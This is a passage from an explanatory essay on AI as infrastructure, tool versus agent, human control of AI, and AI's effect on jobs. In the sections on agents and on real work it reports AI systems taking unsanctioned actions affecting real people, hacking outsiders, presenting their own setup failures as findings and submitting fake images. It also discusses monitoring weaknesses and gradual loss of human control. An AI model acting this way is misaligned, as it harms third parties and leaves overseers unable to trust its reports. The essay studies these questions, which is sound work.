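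- **Dependence.** Mark Cooper, whom Frischmann quotes, thinks the nature of the service matters more than the number of suppliers. If hospitals and courts could no longer work without language models, this would be a reason to regulate even a crowded market.

Altman's critics appear to have both in mind. The Tom's Guide article *'People will buy intelligence from us on a meter'* describes their worry about who would control the supply.

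But a duty to serve everyone would fit AI awkwardly. A telephone company connects a call without asking what it is about, but few people want an AI company to help with a weapon without asking questions. Electrical safety rules are probably a better model, since a supplier can refuse to connect a house with dangerous wiring. Governments could adopt either safety rules of this kind or price controls without the other.

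### Carr's warning

In 2003 the business writer Nicholas Carr argued in the *Harvard Business Review* that companies should spend less on information technology, which he called infrastructure. He reasoned that a resource gives a firm an advantage when it is scarce. Some early users of railways, electric power and then computers gained an advantage, but once every competitor could buy these technologies on similar terms, they became a cost of doing business. He also advised managers to let others go first and to worry more about failures than about missed opportunities.

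Erik Larson makes nearly the same argument about AI in *5 More Mistakes About AI*. His example is the Oakland A's baseball team, which won games by using statistics that its rivals ignored, until the rivals hired analysts too. Larson expects AI to follow the same course and writes that "once generalized, it becomes infrastructure". His evidence about AI is weaker than the baseball example. In an experiment he cites, programmers with an AI assistant finished their tasks about 55 per cent faster, but the experiment didn't measure whether their employers gained an edge or lost it again.

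Carr's argument depends on the technology being widely available, and AI mostly is. Dhar wrote in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* in 2023 that pre-trained models had already made intelligence a "commoditized" technology that users could configure for many purposes. The argument is also easier to apply when the product is much the same whoever sells it, as electricity is, but AI models still differ a great deal in late 2026. On the insurance test *InsClaimBench*, the strongest model correctly settled about 25 more claims per hundred than the weakest.

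Suppose each mistake costs an insurer $20 of an adjuster's time. The stronger model would be worth up to $5 more per claim than the weaker one, because it makes 25 fewer mistakes per hundred claims. On simpler work, where the weaker model was right 99 per cent of the time and the stronger one 99.5 per cent, the stronger model would be worth only 10 cents more. A large price gap can therefore last for hard tasks, while easy tasks go to the cheapest model.

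This still doesn't give the insurer a lasting advantage, because its rival can rent the better model the next day. Carr's conclusion holds even if some models are better than others, as long as everyone can buy access to the best one. It would fail if the company that trained the best model kept it for its own use or sold it only to chosen customers. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes AI infrastructure as a "gatekeeping layer" that determines who can build what, and AI would be scarce for a firm that was denied access.

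Firms may also gain more from what they build around a model than from the model itself. Carr himself noted that some manufacturers gained an advantage from electricity because they saw sooner than others how to rearrange a factory. An insurer with good records, well-tested procedures and adjusters who know when to distrust the model would have a similar advantage, which a competitor could not rent.

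Carr's argument is worse news for the companies that sell models than for their customers. If an insurer can replace one model with another without rewriting its software, models have become something like interchangeable parts, and sellers will have to compete on price. Lower prices would help insurers but make it harder for any seller with a trillion dollars of commitments to meet them.

Larson concludes that talk of mass unemployment is wrongheaded, because the advantage will return to talented people. This does not follow, because how much a technology changes the economy is separate from who gets ahead by using it. Electric motors gave few factory owners a lasting lead over their competitors, but they changed what nearly all of them did.

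### Agents on a meter

Infrastructure can include agents, as the postal service does. Neither Frischmann's three conditions nor Star and Ruhleder's eight signs exclude a resource that makes decisions, and charging for AI by usage doesn't make it passive.

AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes. A customer can spend tokens on translating a letter, or on an agent that works through a month of claims and decides for itself which records to open. Companies meter both uses in the same way. *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)* (2026) asks as its central question whether the power to make decisions will become embedded in critical infrastructure, and proposes an "Autonomy Index" to measure it.

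If it does, the habit of taking infrastructure for granted could become a problem. Nobody needs to check whether a water pipe has started doing something new, but an AI agent that handles insurance claims could start refusing them for a reason nobody had approved. An insurer that had stopped paying attention to the agent might not find out for months.

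## Is AI a tool or an agent?

An AI agent that settles insurance claims makes choices that people used to make. It decides which records to open, when it has read enough and whether a doubtful claim needs a second look. A lathe makes no such choices, and most AI products fall somewhere in between. Four questions help to place them:

1. Who sets the goal?
2. Who chooses the steps?
3. How long does the system run with nobody watching?
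4. What can it change without a person's help?

### From a lathe to a coding agent

A lathe operator decides what to make and how to cut it. A *numerically controlled* machine tool moves its own cutter, but it follows a list of movements a programmer wrote beforehand. A chatbot writes a reply that nobody planned, then waits for the next message. A 2026 coding agent such as Claude Code tries to fix a bug, tests the result and tries again if the test fails.

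| System | Who sets the goal? | Who chooses the steps? | Time unsupervised | What can it change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lathe | The operator | The operator | One cut | The piece of metal |
| Numerically controlled machine | An engineer | A programmer, in advance | One part, or a night's batch | The piece of metal |
| Chatbot | The user | The model, within its reply | Seconds or minutes | Nothing, until someone acts on the reply |
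| Coding agent | The user, often loosely | Mostly the agent | Hours or more | Files, programs and whatever else it has permission to use |

These systems can't be ranked on a single scale from tool to agent. A numerically controlled machine can cut parts all night in an empty workshop, far longer than a chatbot takes to answer, but it makes no choices. A chatbot chooses every word of its answer but can't act on what it writes. A coding agent can both work unattended for hours and choose what to do, a combination few earlier machines had.

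By mid-2026, agents were choosing many steps themselves. METR (2026) reported that agents could rebuild complex programs that would take people weeks to rebuild, in a different programming language and without seeing the original code. A person still set the target in that test, which was for the new program to behave like the old one.

Agents did worse when they also had to work out what mattered. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

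The first question in the list is therefore harder to answer than it seems. The instruction "Fix this failing test" leaves an agent little to interpret. When an insurer tells an agent to "reduce the backlog of claims", the insurer has set the goal, but the agent has to decide most of what it means. It could settle the easy claims first, work faster or refuse more people.

An agent can also exceed a clear assignment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute. People explain such behaviour differently depending on what they think AI is. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a critic's complaint about a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed "misconfiguration" for incidents of Claude hacking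 outsiders and denied that they were evidence of misaligned goals. An engineer might describe a faulty machine that way. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

### Karnofsky's case for tools

The argument over whether AI has to be an agent is older than language models. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the Singularity Institute, a small research group that feared superintelligent machines with the wrong goals, had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example, quoted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he could, but only displays them, and the driver is free to ignore them.

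*Tools versus agents*, another post from the debate that followed, gives Karnofsky's definitions. Both kinds of AI start by calculating which action, *A*, would maximise some quantity, *P*, given a set of data, *D*. They differ in what comes next:

- **A tool** reports the calculation in a form people can follow. The report includes the action, its likely intermediate effects and other actions that would also score well.
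- **An agent** carries out *A*.

Suppose someone asks an AI for a way to prevent human suffering, and it produces two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. An agent might carry out the first plan, while a tool would show both to a person, who could reject the first.

This protects people only if they can understand the report. Most readers would notice a plan to kill everybody, but they might miss one harmful step among ten thousand. A tool is also very easy to turn into an agent, because both rely on the same calculation, which is the difficult part. Karnofsky himself pointed out that Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could either answer by itself or list its best candidates for a person to consider, so his proposal depended on people continuing to prefer the list.

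### Why Branwen expected agents to win

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen gave two reasons to think AI systems wouldn't remain tools. The first is commercial. Suppose a model can process an insurance claim in one minute, and an adjuster needs four minutes to check its proposal. The model can settle 60 claims an hour alone, but only 15 if the adjuster has to approve each one. If the model became twice as fast, it could settle 120 alone, but still only 15 with the adjuster. Requiring human approval therefore reduces output by more as the technology improves.

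Branwen's other reason is that being able to act should make a system more intelligent. Such a system can choose which data to study, look up a fact it lacks, run an experiment or spend longer on the hard part of a problem, so it should give better answers even to questions that call for no action. If so, a company that insisted on tools would get worse advice as well as slower work.

Both reasons assume that the extra speed or quality outweighs the mistakes a person would have caught. It probably does for a $40 lost luggage claim. For a factory fire, four minutes of an adjuster's time costs very little compared with a wrong decision, so an insurer could rationally keep paying for it however fast the model became.

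### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questioned whether highly capable AI had to be a single agent. Researchers had mostly imagined it as one mind with its own aims. Drexler started from the fact that AI developers produce systems that perform tasks. Such a *service*, for example translating a contract, delivers a limited result with limited time and resources. Services could eventually cover nearly every task people do, including developing new services, without any one of them having a long-term aim. Agents would be one kind of product among many.

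Drexler also answered the commercial argument, concluding that competition gives companies little reason to hand their strategy to AI. Competition rewards speed in small decisions that come up constantly, such as how to steer a car around a pothole. In large decisions, such as whether an insurer should stop covering houses on a flood plain, quality matters more than speed. A system that could make such a decision well could also give the directors several good options to choose from.

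### What the products of 2026 have settled

Karnofsky was right that AI could be extremely useful when it only provides information, which is how hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. But companies now sell the same models as agents, which differ mainly in the software around the model and the permissions a customer gives it. Any customer can choose to let the model act, so the option of using it only for information is a weak basis for safety.

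Branwen's commercial prediction has held up best. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that companies are trying to make AI more agentic because their users want it. It also argues that developers can't simply choose to make a docile tool, because training a model to be more effective tends to make it more driven. The results on intelligence also look much as Branwen expected, since a chatbot that searches the web or runs a calculation before replying is taking actions to answer better.

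Drexler predicted the form of AI products well. Customers mostly buy them to do bounded jobs, and developers often divide a large project among several agents with separate roles. He was less accurate about the underlying technology, because he expected specialised services to run on specialised systems. Instead, one general model now translates, writes code and reads insurance policies. He later accepted that language models might make general agents easier to build than he had thought.

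His claim about strategy is hard to check. Directors who accept whatever plan a model produces still meet and vote, so to outsiders they appear to be in charge.

### Markets, bureaucracies and language models

In a 2025 article in *Science*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, scholars from different fields, describe large models as cultural and social technologies, which let people use information that other people have gathered. They think it is a mistake to look for an agent in these models, which they compare with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies.

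The comparison with markets is less obvious. The price of wheat reflects what thousands of farmers, millers and shippers know about harvests and demand, although none of them knows all of it. A bureaucracy similarly condenses information into forms and categories. An insurer's file reduces a family's burnt kitchen to a date, a cause and a sum of money, so that someone who never saw the kitchen can decide the claim. Both prices and files leave out a lot of detail. A language model condenses an enormous amount of writing, and it too loses detail and repeats the slant of its sources. On this view, the useful questions are who gains and who loses from the new way of organising knowledge.

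This explains a chatbot rather well but a coding agent less well, because the agent runs the program it has written, sees an error that nobody has written about, and changes its next step. It uses some new information that it collected itself.

Comparing AI to markets and bureaucracies doesn't imply that people will stay in control of it. No one person controls the price of wheat, and many governments have struggled to control their own bureaucracies. A bureaucracy has no mind, but it can still reject a valid claim for reasons none of its staff would defend. Farrell and colleagues could be right that AI is a social technology, even if it turns out to be very hard to control.

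### Can people keep control?

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI agents. In *AI as Normal Technology* they distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. However well a model reasons about insurance, it can't pay a claim until somebody connects it to a bank account. People decide which connections to make, and they can limit them without relying on the model to have good goals. An insurer might let an agent read every file but require a signature for payments over $1,000. It could also keep a record of each decision and have the agent stopped automatically if refusals double in a day.

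Narayanan and Kapoor also think companies will want AI they can control, because an agent that nobody can control is a bad product. An insurer that deployed one, for example, would face lawsuits and angry customers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of specifying and supervising work as machines do more of it.

Critics of this view usually worry that people will give up decisions one at a time, each for a good reason, rather than in one dramatic handover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this argument from firms to culture and government.

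Suppose an insurer's AI agent makes recommendations on 1,000 claims a week, and adjusters must approve each one. After a year, the adjusters find that they almost never overrule it on the 800 claims under $2,000, so the insurer stops checking those. The next year, the insurer asks adjusters to review only the 30 claims a week that the agent marks as uncertain. The agent now decides 97 per cent of claims, though the insurer never explicitly decided that it should. The adjusters also get less practice, so they are probably worse at judging the 30 claims they still review.

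Stock trading went through a similar change. Computers first evaluated trades for human traders, then carried out simple strategies under close supervision, and by 2012 were executing most trades. Both sides can use this example. People gave up nearly all individual decisions, as the critics would predict. But exchanges kept the power to halt trading when prices fall too far, which is the kind of control Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. A halt works in a stock market because everyone can see the price. An insurer would need an equally visible sign that its agent had started to refuse valid claims.

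AI companies have published some evidence on how well such controls work. In an August 2026 report on the risks of its own models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The estimate for high-stakes settings went from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

In October METR published an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods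 would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was relatively lightweight because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a lot more private data. It also found catastrophic risk low in November, but METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

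The reason for the October verdict matters more here than the verdict itself. If risk is low because models can't yet do enough damage, the risk will rise as models improve unless something else improves too. METR also found monitoring weaker than it had looked. This matters even if, as Narayanan and Kapoor could reply, they never relied on a model's good intentions, because monitoring is one of the outside controls they do rely on.

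### Resilience or a slower pace?

People who see AI as a tool tend to favour laws that apply to whoever uses it. Insurance regulators can require a right of appeal against an automated refusal, and courts can hold an insurer liable for a bad one, whatever software it used. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour *resilience*, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Against fraudulent email, for example, they would put the defences in email filters and web browsers, because a model asked to write a persuasive message can't distinguish a shop from a swindler. Those defences also work against swindlers who write their own messages.

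Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of policies that restrict powerful AI to a few trusted organizations. If everyone depends on two or three companies, one failure can affect everyone at once.

Anthropic's chief executive wants governments to act earlier, while companies are still building the models. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed in November with five principles for a law on the most advanced models:

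- **Risk assessment:** developers would have to assess the dangers of their models.
- **Testing and auditing:** outsiders would check the results.
- **Embedded evaluators:** independent testers would work inside the companies, with access like an employee's.
- **A speed limit:** a company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- **Pacing:** government could block training runs that looked too risky.

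Amodei opposes a complete pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic has voluntarily started to follow some of the principles. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports the best-known step, a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. Anthropic has also adopted a waiting period of only 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei proposes for the law.

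Some critics of the plan share its aim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to its underlying belief that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small, and considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that the company calling for a slowdown was ahead in the race.

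The two approaches overlap more than one might expect from their supporters' arguments. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with an AI law, and wants states to be free to pass stricter rules in most areas. A wait of 60 to 90 days would also build resilience by giving software companies time to repair weaknesses that a stronger model might expose. The two approaches conflict over the power to block training. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most harm depends on how people deploy a model, so stopping its development is a blunt remedy that could leave fewer companies in control. But if an agent could do serious damage while its developer was still testing it, a rule for insurers and hospitals would apply too late to prevent it.

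## Does general capability break the comparison?

The comparison with precision manufacturing may fail if AI can learn most kinds of work, because it could then also learn the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. Machines have been taking over jobs for more than two centuries without leaving most people idle. John Hall's rifle-making machines, for example, created plenty of work for mechanics. But perhaps people kept finding work only because each machine could do so little.

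### Nowhere left to move

The argument has five steps:

1. Each earlier machine did a narrow set of tasks.
2. By making goods cheaper, machines left people with more money for other things, and some of that spending created new kinds of work.
3. Machines couldn't do the new work, so employers had to hire people for it.
4. An AI system that can learn most tasks could learn the new ones too, perhaps faster than a person could retrain.
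5. Once the system is also cheaper than a person at the new tasks, employers have little reason to hire anyone.

Suppose an insurer automates its claims processing and then needs people to audit the refusals. A power loom could not do the office job that a displaced weaver moved into, but a sufficiently general model might learn to audit refusals before the insurer has hired anyone to do it.

Economists' standard reply is *comparative advantage*. Suppose an insurer's AI system can settle 60 claims or write 6 fraud reports in an hour, while a person can settle 10 claims or write 4 reports. The system is better at both. But in the time it takes to write one report, the system could settle 10 claims, while a person could settle only 2.5. If AI time is scarce, the insurer should use it for claims and pay people to write the reports.

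If this reply is right, people will have work, but not necessarily at a decent wage. If an hour of AI time costs $120 and produces six reports, each report costs $20, and it is worth paying a person who writes four reports an hour up to $80 an hour. If AI time falls to $3 an hour, each report costs 50 cents, and the same person's work is worth at most $2 an hour. The argument therefore depends on the price of AI as much as on its abilities, and the fifth step could fail even if the fourth is true.

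### Is AI labour or capital?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* that economics courses make this possibility hard to see. Economists divide the inputs to production into labour, which people supply, and capital, such as machines and buildings. They tend to class artificial general intelligence (AGI) as capital, along with injection-moulding machines, because it would not be human. By AGI, Byrnes means chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remote-controlled robots that together can do what ambitious adults do, including founding companies and learning new skills. Unlike an injection-moulding machine, AGI could notice that its product had stopped selling and go into another business.

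Byrnes also draws a less comforting conclusion from a principle that economists use to reassure people about automation. There is no fixed "lump of labour", so new workers need not take jobs from existing ones. When a population grows, the extra people find new things to do, and demand rises for nearly everything. Byrnes agrees, but thinks there would likewise be profitable work for more copies of an AGI, however many already existed. Meanwhile, the cost of making each copy would fall as manufacturers gained experience, as it does for most products. Lower costs would lead firms to build more copies, which would lower costs again. Byrnes concludes that the market for AGI could not settle at a stable price.

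That conclusion is probably too strong. A market can clear today even if the price is different tomorrow, and economists are used to studying growing economies. Shortages of chips or electricity could also make each extra copy more expensive, though Byrnes expects designers to find ways around shortages and notes that the human brain runs on cheap and plentiful ingredients. Still, the point about the lump of labour holds even if the market does settle, because showing that there will always be more work doesn't show that people will do it.

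Byrnes's other two complaints are that economists treat GDP as a measure of how much the world is changing, and that they assume AGI would trade with people instead of taking what it wanted. The last complaint depends on what goals AGI would have, but the argument about jobs does not, since even a perfectly obedient system could do all the work that people are paid for.

Many economists would answer that they understand AGI but don't expect it soon. Byrnes accepts that position as long as they state it. He criticises Daron Acemoglu for making a ten-year forecast in which he assumed, without saying so, that no new methods would go far beyond today's language models, which hardly existed ten years earlier. In 2025 Byrnes also thought that a language model asked to found and run a company would "crash and burn". The AGI he had in mind was therefore hypothetical, and how much of his argument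 applies to the AI of late 2026 depends on what that AI can do.

The economist Jakub Growiec, who shares many of Byrnes's worries, proposes dividing production differently. In his 2022 book *Accelerating Economic Growth*, he separates physical work, which he calls hardware, from the processing of information, which he calls software. Either people or machines can supply each of them:

| | Supplied by people | Supplied by machines |
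|---|---|---|
| Physical work | Muscles | Steam engines, lathes, robots |
| Information processing | Brains | Computer programs, AI models |

Making a rifle part takes both force and instructions. Hall's machines supplied the force, while people supplied nearly all the instructions by designing the fixtures and setting up the cuts. For most of the industrial era, people whose muscles were no longer needed could move to work that used their brains. Ordinary software has been taking over parts of that work for decades, and a general AI system could take over most of the rest. Growiec's table includes only force and instructions, so it has no third kind of work for people to move to.

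Some people will want a human to do certain work, such as being their priest or chess opponent, however good the machine is. This demand could keep quite a lot of people employed, but it would support fewer jobs than office work as a whole.

### What steam could not do

A technology can have a wide range of uses even if its own abilities are narrow. Steam engines pumped out mines, drove looms and pulled trains, but the engine just supplied motion, and somebody had to build a pump, a loom or a locomotive to use it. Electricity could provide light, heat and signals as well as motion, but each required a different device.

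Steam and AI can therefore both count as general-purpose technologies, even though a language model has broader abilities than any steam engine had. The model needs only new instructions to switch from one kind of work to another.

But the fourth step of the argument is about tasks that don't exist yet, so even a very long list of abilities would not be enough. A factory with a thousand special-purpose machines can still be useless for a new task. The argument requires a system that can pick up unfamiliar work, ideally without its developer retraining it.

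### A 27-hour task, a theorem and a protein

The most widely cited measure of progress is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR sets each task's length by timing people on a large set of tasks. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to find the length at which a model's success rate falls to 50 per cent. A model with a 27-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 27 hours, though the model itself may take much less time.

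METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The leading models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The trend looks more certain than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. With an error that large, the true value of the 27-hour figure could be from about 12 to 62 hours. This matters less than it seems, because at the current pace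 horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months.

ErnestScribbler could not rule out that more capable people had attempted the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time. Fithian (2026) found another problem after examining 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so models could progress from one to the other quite easily. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder than going from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons may therefore have overstated progress. This problem can't explain much of the latest growth, because the best models are now far beyond 30 minutes.

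Even if time horizons are accurate, they measure depth more than breadth, because most of METR's tasks involve software. A model that progresses from one-hour to 27-hour programming jobs has become much better at sustained work in one field, but it may be no better at comforting a customer whose house has burnt down.

Mathematics provides strong evidence that AI can do original work, though only in a field where a computer can confirm that the work is right. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no fast way to do it. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for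 years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. The model therefore can't just have been repeating something from its training data.

The best evidence of breadth comes from biology. In November OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins, a job that scientists usually give to specialised models, by reasoning and writing code. About 11 per cent of the designs bound their targets in laboratory tests. Nobody had to rebuild the models for this task, whereas an engineer would have had to rebuild a mine pump to make it a locomotive. Specialised biology models did supply some of the sequences and help choose candidates. But people also use specialised tools, and few would say that a machinist who uses a lathe lacks skill.

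An 11 per cent success rate is more useful in a laboratory than in an office, because a laboratory can test many designs and keep one that works, while an insurer can send a customer only one decision. If each design succeeded independently, testing 20 would give a laboratory about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that worked.

### Uneven ability

People who are good at one kind of mathematics are usually good at the easier kinds too, but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, that an AI model can do brilliantly on one problem and fail on another that looks much the same. In one of her examples, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The total is 190,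 because the small kiwis still count. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems of this kind than on the originals.

Mitchell thinks that test scores often make AI look more capable than it is. A model may have seen the questions during training. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. A model can also be right for the wrong reason. One system that classified photographs of skin lesions had partly learned to look for a ruler, because doctors often put one beside a malignant lesion. And a bar exam score is presumably weaker evidence of a model's ability than of a law student's, because the exam's designers could assume that no candidate had memorised much of the internet.

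These examples are getting old and are weak evidence about what the models of late 2026 can't do. A model also can't have memorised the proof of a conjecture that nobody had proved. But newer tests still show large gaps between different kinds of task. METR's update included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

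The way developers train models explains much of this pattern. In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. A computer can check a proof or run a program's tests in seconds, so developers can repeat this an enormous number of times. This is much harder when success is vague or slow to appear, as when a scientist chooses what to study next. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but it measured this mainly in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress might not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

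Progress is slower on hard-to-score tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on them too. AI does plenty of work badly, but this improvement makes it hard for a displaced worker to predict which work AI will still do badly by the time they have retrained for it.

### From a test to a paid job

A test usually supplies everything needed to answer the question, whereas people at work have to find the right files, notice when instructions contradict each other and guess what the boss will dislike. In 2025 OpenAI reported that leading models were approaching the quality of industry experts on GDPval, its test of economically valuable tasks. Mitchell objects that comparisons like this rely on benchmarks rather than long observation of models in real settings.

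Epoch AI has tried to narrow the gap by testing models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marking the results by the standards it applies to employees. In Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have either rejected each piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was studying too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the newer versions had not met the employee standard either.

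Epoch's choice of tasks makes AI look a little weaker than it is. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the researchers keep removing tasks that AI has mastered, AI will always seem to fail at most of the remaining tasks.

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety launched in October 2025, provides a larger sample of 240 real projects from the freelance marketplace Upwork. They cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

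At the launch, the best agent succeeded on only 2.5 per cent of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent, with Opus 4.8 second at 8.3 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's post *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. US export controls interrupted the test after Fable 5 had attempted 218 projects, but it would have scored 14.6 per cent even if it had failed all the others. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so the best score is probably higher by now.

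Some of the improvement came from how the Center for AI Safety organised the work. A second agent inspected each piece as a demanding client would and sent it back until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, three times the limit for the other models. The projects were worth about $600 on average, so an agent that succeeds can already be much cheaper than a person. An agent that fails five times out of six saves less, especially if the client has to work out which result is good.

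Reviewing the work is difficult even for AI. When the Center for AI Safety tried using AI models as reviewers, the models overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its design, which a reviewer discovered only by opening the 3D model. Across the index's varied fields, projects that took people longer were not reliably harder for AI. A 27-hour time horizon in software is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can finish a ten-hour animation.

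Even within one company, results vary widely by task. In November OpenAI published figures on its own research in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarises them: agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded on 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

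In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam used data of this kind to estimate the length of the tasks that agents can complete at work 80 per cent of the time. Benchmark scores would predict lengths 33 times as long for the same OpenAI models and 41 times as long for the Google ones. The exact ratios are uncertain, because Naam converted a general index of test scores into hours and because researchers may give agents some tasks that nobody could complete. But those problems would have to be very large to account for the whole gap.

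New work for people is still appearing. A November study by OpenAI and Upwork, *Work at the Frontier*, found that clients wanted new combinations of skills, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. We would expect this from the second and third steps of the argument. It would count against the fourth only if AI remained unable to do that work, which a single study of today's market can't show.

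### Nursing and repairs

Language models can't lift a patient or mend a roof. Some AI can control a robot, but the robot has to be able to do the work and be cheap enough to compete with a person.

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. They are fairly good at driving and warehouse work, but can do little of what nurses and general repair workers do, even in highly controlled conditions. Together, robots and language models could do at least some version of about 80 per cent of job tasks, measured by working time, and much of the rest is highly interpersonal.

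Robots are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3 per cent of job tasks, and if their prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 per cent. Their abilities are also growing slowly. Each year robots become able to do about 2 per cent of the physical work they previously couldn't, and at that rate they still wouldn't be able to do half of today's remaining work in 34 years.

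Both forecasts assume that the past is a good guide, which people who expect AGI deny. If AI became better at designing robots than today's engineers, prices could fall much faster. Until then, physical work is the largest gap in the argument that displaced workers would have nowhere to go.

Office workers may find it hard to move into this kind of work, however. An insurance adjuster of 55 can't easily become a roofer, and becoming a nurse takes years of training. If large numbers of office workers did switch, they would compete with one another and with the people already in those jobs, so pay would probably fall unless demand for nursing and repairs grew as quickly as the number of workers. Earlier machines usually left people several kinds of work to choose from, but AI could leave them only jobs that they can't do or that pay much less, long before it can do every job.

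## How much work must AI do before economic growth changes?

In normal times the American economy grows by about 2 per cent a year. AI could put many office workers out of a job without changing that rate much, or it could raise the rate severalfold. Economists on both sides mostly use the same kind of model, in which the economy is a long list of tasks and AI takes over some of them. They disagree about how many tasks AI will take over, how soon, and how much the remaining tasks will limit growth.

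### Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent

If AI is a tool that makes some tasks cheaper, a single multiplication gives its effect on total factor productivity:

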